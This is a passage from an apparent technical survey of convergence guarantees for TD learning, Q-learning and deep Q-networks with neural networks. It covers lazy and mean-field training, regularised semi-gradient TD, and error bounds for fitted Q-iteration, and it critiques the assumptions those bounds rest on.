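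Xu and Gu also bound the distance to Q*. One term in the bound is 3/(1 − γ)² times the squared error of the best approximation to Q* in the linearised class. They derive this factor by assuming that ΠT shrinks the error by a factor of γ at every state-action pair, which is not true in general. The near-greedy condition does not justify this assumption, because it applies only to functions in the class. If the class contains Q*, the approximation error is zero and this problem does not arise.

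This error need not vanish as the network gets wider, although they also suggest that it does. Their ball shrinks like 1/√m while the gradients grow like √m, so training can change an estimate by at most a constant amount, whatever the width. If Q* is further than that from the starting estimates, adding units does not bring it into the class.

The spiral example shows that lazy training can turn divergence into convergence without making the estimates accurate. In *Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear function approximation*, Agazzi and Lu (2019) shifted the spiral so that training starts from an output of zero, multiplied the function by 100 and rescaled the update to match. The parameter then moves only slightly, so the estimates follow an almost straight piece of the curve. With these changes, on-policy learning converged. However, a calculation that replaces the curve with a straight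 line shows that the estimates settle about 12% further from the correct values than they started.

Agazzi and Lu prove that lazy on-policy learning converges exponentially fast for general smooth functions. It reaches the correct values when there are finitely many states and enough parameters. With fewer parameters, it reaches a local solution whose error is at most about 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error possible in the linearised class.

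### Infinitely many units and finitely many states

Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2021), in *Asymptotics of Reinforcement Learning with Neural Networks*, study a case in which the network can represent Q*. There are finitely many states, the agent chooses actions by a fixed random policy, and the network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation function. As the number of units goes to infinity, with a step size inversely proportional to that number, the estimates follow

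dQ/dt = KD(TQ − Q)

where K is the kernel at the start of training, multiplied by a step-size constant, and D contains the data shares. The distribution of the weights stays the same throughout, yet the estimates change, because a great many tiny weight changes add up.

K is positive definite if the activation function is suitable and no two inputs point in the same direction. KD is then invertible, so the right-hand side is zero only when TQ = Q. The only equilibrium is therefore Q*, so if the estimates converge, they converge to Q*.

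Proving that very wide networks converge is harder. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos prove it only for γ < 2/(1 + K), where K is now the number of actions, and report that they could not extend the proof to every γ below 1. The restriction comes from the maximum over actions in the Q-learning target. If every action is equally likely, the mean square of the largest error in a state is at most K times the mean square error in the data. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to this bound relaxes the limit on γ to 1/√K, which the near-greedy condition also gave for a fully flexible class.

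| Number of actions | Published limit on γ | Limit from Cauchy–Schwarz |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 18 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

Any proof for larger γ will have to rely on more than the kernel being positive definite. The kernel in Baird's star is also positive definite, because the feature vectors are linearly independent, but the estimates still diverge. The kernel of a randomly initialised network may prevent this divergence, but nobody has shown that it always does.

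For tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, Sirignano and Spiliopoulos prove convergence for every γ up to and including 1. Their network has a separate set of output weights for each time step. The value at the end is known, so the estimates for the step before it have fixed targets and converge as in ordinary regression. Once they converge, they provide fixed targets for the previous step, and so on back to the start. No estimate feeds into its own target, so the feedback loop that causes divergence cannot form.

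In these results, the number of units goes to infinity first, over a fixed period of training, and the training time grows only after that. They do not show that a network of any finite width converges if it trains forever.

### Networks that learn their features

Lazy training depends on the factor 1/√m in front of the sum. If the factor were 1/m, each active unit in the opening example would have to move by 2, twice its initial length, to raise the output by 1. The features then change substantially, however wide the network is. This is the mean-field regime, in which theorists describe the network by how the distribution of its units' weights changes.

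The value estimate is linear in this distribution, although it is nonlinear in each unit's weights. Agazzi and Lu use this to prove that if on-policy value estimation converges in the mean-field regime, it converges to the correct values. At an equilibrium, the product of the temporal-difference error and any unit's hidden feature must average to zero. If the units cover all possible hidden weights, and their features together can approximate any function, the expected error must be zero in every state.

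This argument requires a broad enough initial distribution, and Agazzi and Lu show that training preserves the necessary coverage for any finite time. They do not prove that the estimates converge. Mean-field training therefore offers a richer class of functions than lazy training, but without a proof of convergence.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Can Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Learn Representation?*, obtain a partial guarantee for Q-learning. They multiply the mean-field network by a constant α, so that α = √m gives back the lazy scaling. Under the near-greedy assumption, at some moment during a training period of length T, the mean squared distance to the projected solution is at most of order

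1/T + 1/α

The guarantee covers only the best moment of the run. It does not identify that moment, and the estimates may get worse again afterwards. More training does not remove the 1/α term from the error bound. Doubling α halves this term, but it also quarters the bound on how far the distribution of units can move, as measured by the χ² divergence. The error bound is therefore smallest when the features hardly change.

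Zhang and colleagues state the near-greedy assumption for the whole mean-field class. Because this class is very flexible, the limit of 1/√K on the discount factor can apply here too. Their bound on the gap between a finite-width network and the infinite-width limit grows exponentially with T, so keeping the gap small over a long run may take an enormous number of units.

### Relaxing faster than the target moves

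Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, prove that a mean-field network converges to a single limit while it learns features. They add a penalty that pulls each unit's weights towards zero and random noise that spreads the units out. To analyse the updates, they separate the distribution μ that supplies the targets from the distribution ν that is being trained:

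F(μ,ν) = ½ E[(R + γV_μ(S′) − V_ν(S))²] + (λ/2) E_ν‖θ‖² − τH(ν)

Here θ contains the weights of one unit, λ is the strength of the penalty, τ is the noise level, and H(ν) is the entropy of ν, which is larger when the units are more spread out. With μ frozen, exactly one ν minimizes F. The frozen-target map M sends μ to that ν, so applying M is like fitting a network fully to the outputs of a target network.

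With a frozen target, the noisy updates approach M(μ) exponentially fast, with relaxation rate ρτ. Here ρ comes from the log-Sobolev inequality, which measures how quickly random motion reaches its long-run distribution. In actual training the target also moves, because μ and ν are the same distribution. A constant L_p measures how sensitive the frozen problem is to that movement.

Settai and colleagues prove convergence if

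ρτ > L_p

Under this condition, M shrinks the Wasserstein distance between any two distributions to at most L_p/(ρτ) times its original value. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance the units would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. M therefore has exactly one fixed point, where the network is the best fit to its own targets. The gap between F and its frozen-target minimum falls at least as fast as exp(−2(ρτ − L_p)t), and the distribution of the units approaches the fixed point at half that rate.

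The same proof works for soft Q-learning, which replaces the maximum with the smooth version described in the previous section. The agent can learn from any fixed data distribution, with no near-greedy assumption. These results assume an infinitely wide network that follows exact expected updates in continuous time. Settai and colleagues leave finite networks, finite steps and sampled transitions to future work.

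### How much regularisation the proof needs

The fixed point solves the penalised problem, not the original Bellman equation. For on-policy value estimation, if some distribution of units represents the true values exactly, the root-mean-square error at the fixed point is at most

√(τD_KL/(1 − γ))

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of that distribution from a Gaussian with variance τ/λ. Reducing the noise does not remove this bound, because D_KL grows roughly like λ/τ. For soft Q-learning, the corresponding bound contains the factor 1/((1 − γ)√d_min), where d_min is the data share of the rarest pair. This is 10,000 if γ = 0.99 and the rarest pair supplies 0.01% of the data.

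An appendix gives an explicit condition that guarantees ρτ > L_p:

λ > D_max B₂ + L_p

D_max is the largest possible temporal-difference error, and B₂ is the largest curvature of a unit's output as a function of its weights. The noise level does not appear, so any positive noise level is enough if the penalty is strong. A sharper estimate of ρ might allow a weaker penalty, but λ must always exceed L_p. Far from zero, the penalty determines the distribution of the units, so ρτ cannot exceed λ.

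A penalty this strong can remove almost everything the network should learn. In one example, a network estimates values from inputs of length 1, with rewards between 0 and 1. Each unit outputs C tanh(c) tanh(wᵀx + b), where c, w and b are its weights and C is a fixed scale. Without data, the penalty and the noise would give the units a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, and the network would output zero. Let L be the largest gradient of a unit's output. The data can shift the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of at most L/λ times the average size of the temporal-difference error, so no estimate can exceed L²/λ times that average.

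Let V_max be the largest estimate in absolute value. The average error is at most 1 + γV_max, because the network fits its targets at least as well as an output of zero would. It follows that

V_max ≤ L²/(λ − γL²)

For these units, L² = 2C², L_p = 2γC², D_max = 1 + (1 + γ)C, and B₂ is at least √2 C. Under the explicit condition, V_max is therefore below √2/(1 + γ), regardless of the scale C or the noise level. For γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.71, while the true value with a reward of 1 at every step is 100.

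Settai and colleagues used much weaker regularisation in their experiments than either condition requires. They evaluated fixed policies on simplified versions of two Atari games, Asterix and Breakout, with 4,096 tanh units, C = 100, γ = 0.99, λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.002. For this network, the explicit condition requires λ to be at least 29,900, and the general condition requires more than 9,900.

On Asterix, the squared temporal-difference error of the unregularised network fell and then rose, and the penalty largely prevented the rise. On Breakout, training was already stable and the penalty helped less. Adding noise to the penalty made only a modest difference. Settai and colleagues did not estimate ρ or L_p for these games and present the results as an illustration, not a test of the theorem.

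## What do the guarantees for fitted Q-iteration say about deep Q-networks?

The guarantees show that a deep Q-network would find a nearly optimal policy if it fitted every set of Bellman targets accurately and its data covered every state and action that any policy could reach. They do not show that gradient training fits the targets this well. Most of these theorems bound the effect of errors in each fit on the final policy, without analyzing the training itself.

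### Neural fitted Q-iteration

Fitted Q-iteration is approximate value iteration with sampled data. Each round uses regression to fit a new Q-function to Bellman targets computed from the previous one. Martin Riedmiller proposed the neural network version in 2005.

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2020) treat fitted Q-iteration as an idealised DQN. They assume that the target network stays frozen until training on the current targets is complete. They also replace the replay buffer with independent samples from a fixed distribution, reasoning that random draws from a very large buffer are nearly independent. A real DQN updates its target network before that training is complete, and its data distribution changes with its policy.

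### How errors accumulate over rounds

Let Qₖ be the function fitted in round k, and let εₖ = TQₖ₋₁ − Qₖ be its misfit. Since Q* = TQ*,

Q* − Qₖ = (TQ* − TQₖ₋₁) + εₖ

As with a table, the difference between two maxima is a weighted average of the differences over the actions. The first bracket is therefore at most γ times an average of |Q* − Qₖ₋₁| over the next state-action pairs, under some policy. Repeating this for K rounds gives

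|Q* − Q_K| ≤ Σₖ γ^(K−k) P_(K−k)|εₖ| + γ^K P_K|Q* − Q₀|

where P_m averages over the pairs the agent could reach after m steps under some sequence of policies. The influence of the starting estimates shrinks by γ each round, and so does that of each old misfit. If every such average of |εₖ| is at most ε, the misfits add up to at most ε/(1 − γ). Acting greedily on the final estimates can multiply the error by a further 2γ/(1 − γ), because the agent may repeat a mistake at every step.

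Regression makes the misfit small on the data, but this bound needs it to be small on the pairs that policies reach. Let κ(m) be the root mean square, over the data, of the ratio between a pair's probability after m steps and its share of the data, for the worst sequence of policies. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average misfit after m steps is at most κ(m) times the root-mean-square misfit on the data. Fan and colleagues combine these ratios into a coverage constant φ, an average of κ(m) with weights (1 − γ)² m γ^(m−1), and obtain

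average loss ≤ 2γφε/(1 − γ)² + 4γ^(K+1) r_max/(1 − γ)²

The loss is Q* minus the true Q-function of the final greedy policy, averaged over any chosen starting distribution. ε is the largest root-mean-square fitting error on the data across all rounds. Fan and colleagues call the first term the statistical error and the second the algorithmic error.

For γ = 0.99, the factor 2γ/(1 − γ)² is 19,800. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, no policy can be more than 200 worse than the optimal one, so even with φ = 1 the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.01. A policy can always take the action that is rarest in the data, so φ is at least the square root of the number of actions. With 18 Atari actions, ε would have to be below 0.0024, even though values can range from −100 to 100. The algorithmic error alone stays above 200 until round 527.

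An agent can play well without accurate value estimates. Some of van Hasselt and colleagues' Atari agents played well even though their estimates were impossibly high. The bound cannot explain their success because it does not account for whether errors change the ranking of the actions.

### The theorem for ReLU networks

Fan and colleagues bound ε using results on regression with ReLU networks in which most weights are zero. Larger networks can approximate the targets more closely but also fit more of the noise. Fan and colleagues balance these two errors by letting the network grow with the number of samples per round, n.

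Suppose states have r continuous coordinates and the Bellman targets have smoothness β, where β = 1 roughly means a bounded slope. Up to logarithmic factors, the statistical error then shrinks like

n^(−β/(2β + r))

which is the best possible rate for regression on such functions. With β = 1 and r = 4, halving the error takes 64 times as many samples. A DQN's input has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 pixel values, and for r = 28,224 the factor would be 2^28,226.

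The theorem avoids such numbers only if the targets have a simpler structure. Fan and colleagues allow the targets to be compositions of functions that each depend on few inputs, and the function that is hardest to estimate determines how fast the error falls as samples are added. For example, if each target is a sum of functions of a single coordinate, with β = 1, halving the error takes eight times as many samples, whatever r is.

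With enough samples and rounds, the loss of the greedy policy goes to zero. For a fixed sample size n, the theorem only bounds the loss. The estimates may not converge, since each round uses new samples.

### Assuming away local optima

The theorem assumes that each regression finds the best fit in the whole network class. Training a network to completion may instead reach a local minimum, and this difference can determine whether the estimates diverge.

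The spiral example from an earlier section shows this. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05 in that example's notation, suppose gradient descent runs from the current parameter to a minimum for the frozen targets. It stops a little further along the spiral, where the distance from the correct values is about 6% larger, so the estimates diverge over many rounds. The best fit on the whole curve lies almost two turns further in, at about 51% of the current distance. If the fit reached this global minimum in every round, the estimates would converge to the correct values.

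The error-propagation bound still holds if training stops at a local minimum, because it applies to any sequence of functions. But ε then includes the optimisation error, which the theorem does not bound. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that finding a global minimum may become exponentially harder as the number of parameters grows, and that random search does not remove this difficulty in general.

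In an appendix, Fan and colleagues replace the assumption with gradient steps on a very wide two-layer network in the lazy regime. Halving their error bound can then require 256 times as many units. Their algorithm also resets the network to its initial weights in every round, whereas a DQN continues from its current weights.

### Coverage

The constant φ is finite only if the data cover every state-action pair that any policy can reach. Suppose a single pair makes up 0.01% of the data, the starting distribution leads the agent to it immediately, and some policy can keep the agent there. Then κ(m) is at least 1/√0.0001 = 100 for every m, so φ is at least 100. For γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the misfit by at least 1.98 million.

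Random transitions help keep φ small, because they stop policies from concentrating the agent on a few states. If no next state is more than C times as likely as it is in the data, and the data contain all actions equally often in each state, φ is at most √(C|A|), where |A| is the number of actions. In a deterministic environment, a policy may lead the agent from many starting states to the same place, which can make φ infinite even if the data are spread evenly.

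### Closure under the Bellman operator

A function class is Bellman complete, or closed under the Bellman operator T, if it contains TQ whenever it contains Q. Projection onto the class then leaves the targets unchanged, so with unlimited data each round applies T exactly and is a contraction, as in the tabular case. Fan and colleagues assume only that the networks can closely approximate TQ for every Q in the class.

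The closure assumption excludes the two-state example with features 1 and 2, where the iteration diverges even with exact fits. The class contains only functions of the form (θ, 2θ), but T sends such a function to (2γθ, 2γθ), which is outside the class unless θ = 0. The example satisfies the other conditions, since the class contains Q*, each regression has a single minimum, and φ is only √2 when both states have equal data. Boyan and Moore's quadratic functions also violated closure because they could not represent the intermediate targets. Baird's star satisfies closure, so only the assumption of full fits rules out its divergence.

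Adding functions to a class can stop it from being closed under the Bellman operator. In the two-state example, the class containing only the zero function is closed, but it is no longer closed once the other multiples of (1, 2) are added. *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) explains that every added function brings a new Bellman target, which the class must also represent. A larger network may therefore approximate Q* better but approximate the Bellman targets of its own functions worse.

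Closure is more plausible in smooth environments. T averages over next states, so TQ depends on the current state only through the reward and the transition probabilities. If these vary smoothly, TQ is smooth even when Q is not. Fan and colleagues argue that closure can also hold when transitions are deterministic. But deterministic transitions do not smooth the network's estimates, so the targets can become steeper as the network grows, whereas their theorem requires a fixed limit on steepness.

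A guarantee requires some condition beyond coverage and the ability to represent the correct values. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* cites a 2021 proof by Foster and colleagues that these two alone do not guarantee learning from a reasonable number of samples. However, the extra condition need not be closure.

Van der Laan and Kallus avoid the need for closure by using the soft maximum described earlier and changing the weights in the regression. Near the soft version of Q*, the soft Bellman operator behaves almost like the operator for one fixed policy, which contracts in a norm weighted by how often that policy visits each state-action pair. Weighting the regression the same way preserves the contraction, with a factor of about √γ. This works only near the solution, so the algorithm starts at a high temperature, where it converges from any starting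 estimates, and cools gradually. Switching later to the ordinary maximum leads to Q* if few states have nearly tied best actions.

The method still needs data that cover the relevant policies, and a function class that can represent the solution. It also assumes that this class is convex, which excludes ordinary networks of finite width.

### Gradient steps and ε-greedy data

*On the Convergence and Sample Complexity Analysis of Deep Q-Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies an algorithm much closer to DQN. The agent collects data with an ε-greedy policy, takes gradient steps towards frozen targets, and then updates the target network. The theorem states that the weights approach a setting W* that represents Q* exactly. The distance to W* shrinks geometrically to order 1/√N, where N is the size of the replay buffer.

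The theorem requires such a W* to exist and the initial weights to be close to it. This local result therefore does not show that training from random weights finds Q*. Zhang and colleagues defend the initialisation condition as the best available for a loss with many local minima. They also assume independent samples from the current policy's long-run distribution.

How far from W* the initial weights may be is proportional to a constant ρ, which measures how much the network's output changes when the weights move away from W* in the direction that affects the output least. With two or more hidden layers, ρ is zero because of the same rescaling of ReLU weights that rules out Xu and Gu's strict inequality. The theorem as stated can therefore apply only to networks with one hidden layer, although Zhang and colleagues present it for any depth.

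They conclude that more exploration allows a worse starting point but slows convergence. For γ = 0.99, the slowdown is negligible in their bound, which multiplies the distance to W* by between 0.99 and 0.990001 per phase. The schedule for ε also depends on this distance, which is unknown. They suggest substituting a bound on it, but that bound contains the initial distance, which is also unknown.

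In experiments on the Atari game Pong with buffers of N = 400 to 2,500 transitions, the shortfall from the maximum score was almost linear in 1/√N. This matches the predicted rate, but we cannot tell from the score whether the estimates approached Q*.

### Dependent and reused data

Consecutive transitions resemble each other, so a replay buffer does not supply independent samples. In *Beyond the Independence Assumption*, Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) measured the dependence on three standard control problems. Sampling from the buffer in blocks reduced it within a batch but did not remove it.

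Later work extends Fan and colleagues' theorem to fully connected networks and to samples whose dependence on one another fades exponentially with the time between them. For targets with smoothness β and effective dimension d, the guaranteed convergence rate in the number of samples n slows from n^(−β/(2β + d)) to n^(−β/(2β + 2d)). With β = 1 and d = 4, halving the error bound takes 1,024 times as many samples instead of 64 times as many.

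Dependence may slow convergence less in practice than the difference between the two rates suggests, since both are upper bounds. Halgryn and colleagues calculate that dependence reduces the effective sample size only by a logarithmic factor. The slower rate arises because their proof squares a measure of the network's complexity.

Their theorem still requires coverage, closure, a global best fit and a fixed data-collecting policy. It also assumes that the noise in the targets is independent of the state and action. The two-state example with actions 1 and 2 violates this assumption because, in state A, action 1 always has the same outcome and action 2 does not.

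*Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions* (Lin, Miao and Zhang, 2026) allows dependent data and reuses the same dataset in every round. Each action is an entire function, such as a map of radiation intensity in cancer treatment. The usual coverage constant depends on probability densities, which do not exist in the standard sense for such actions.

Lin and colleagues instead require that the particular errors a fitted Q-function can make be detectable in the data. In one example, the policy can choose only actions outside the recorded range, yet a small error on the data still implies a small error on those actions. With a kernel regression method, the policy's loss shrinks at a rate of n^(−2/9), up to logarithmic factors. This loss is measured against the best policy in a fixed smooth class, not against Q*. The theory also covers a type of neural network and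 continuous states, but the Q-functions must still be able to approximate the Bellman targets.

| Result | Data | Bellman closure | Fit in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Independent, covering all policies | Approximate | Global best fit |
| van der Laan and Kallus | Independent batches, covering the relevant policies | Not required | Weighted best fit in a convex class |
| Zhang and colleagues | Independent, from the current ε-greedy policy | Replaced by exact representation of Q* | Gradient steps from a start near W* |
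| Halgryn and colleagues | Dependent, from a fixed policy | Approximate | Global best fit |
| Lin and colleagues | Dependent and reused, revealing the relevant errors | Targets must be approximable | Kernel regression or a neural network |

### Smoothness in continuous state spaces

Random motion of the state can produce the smooth targets that Fan and colleagues assume. *Deep Q-Learning on Hölder Spaces* (Qi, 2026) studies control in continuous time when noise pushes the state in every direction. Taking the maximum over actions can create kinks in the value function, but averaging over the noise smooths them. The resulting targets are twice differentiable in the state but are only guaranteed to have a bounded slope in the action.

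This smoothing weakens as the time between decisions shrinks, so guaranteeing a given accuracy requires a larger network. Qi assumes known dynamics and analyses the exact targets, and explicitly does not claim convergence for Q-learning with sampled data, exploration and gradient training.

Rawat and Rust cite a 1989 result by Chow and Tsitsiklis that, for continuous problems without special structure, the worst-case computation of any algorithm grows exponentially with the number of state and action variables. For γ = 0.99 and an allowed error of 1, each additional state variable multiplies the lower bound on computation by 10,000. A neural network can avoid this growth only on problems with favourable structure, such as targets built from functions of a few variables.
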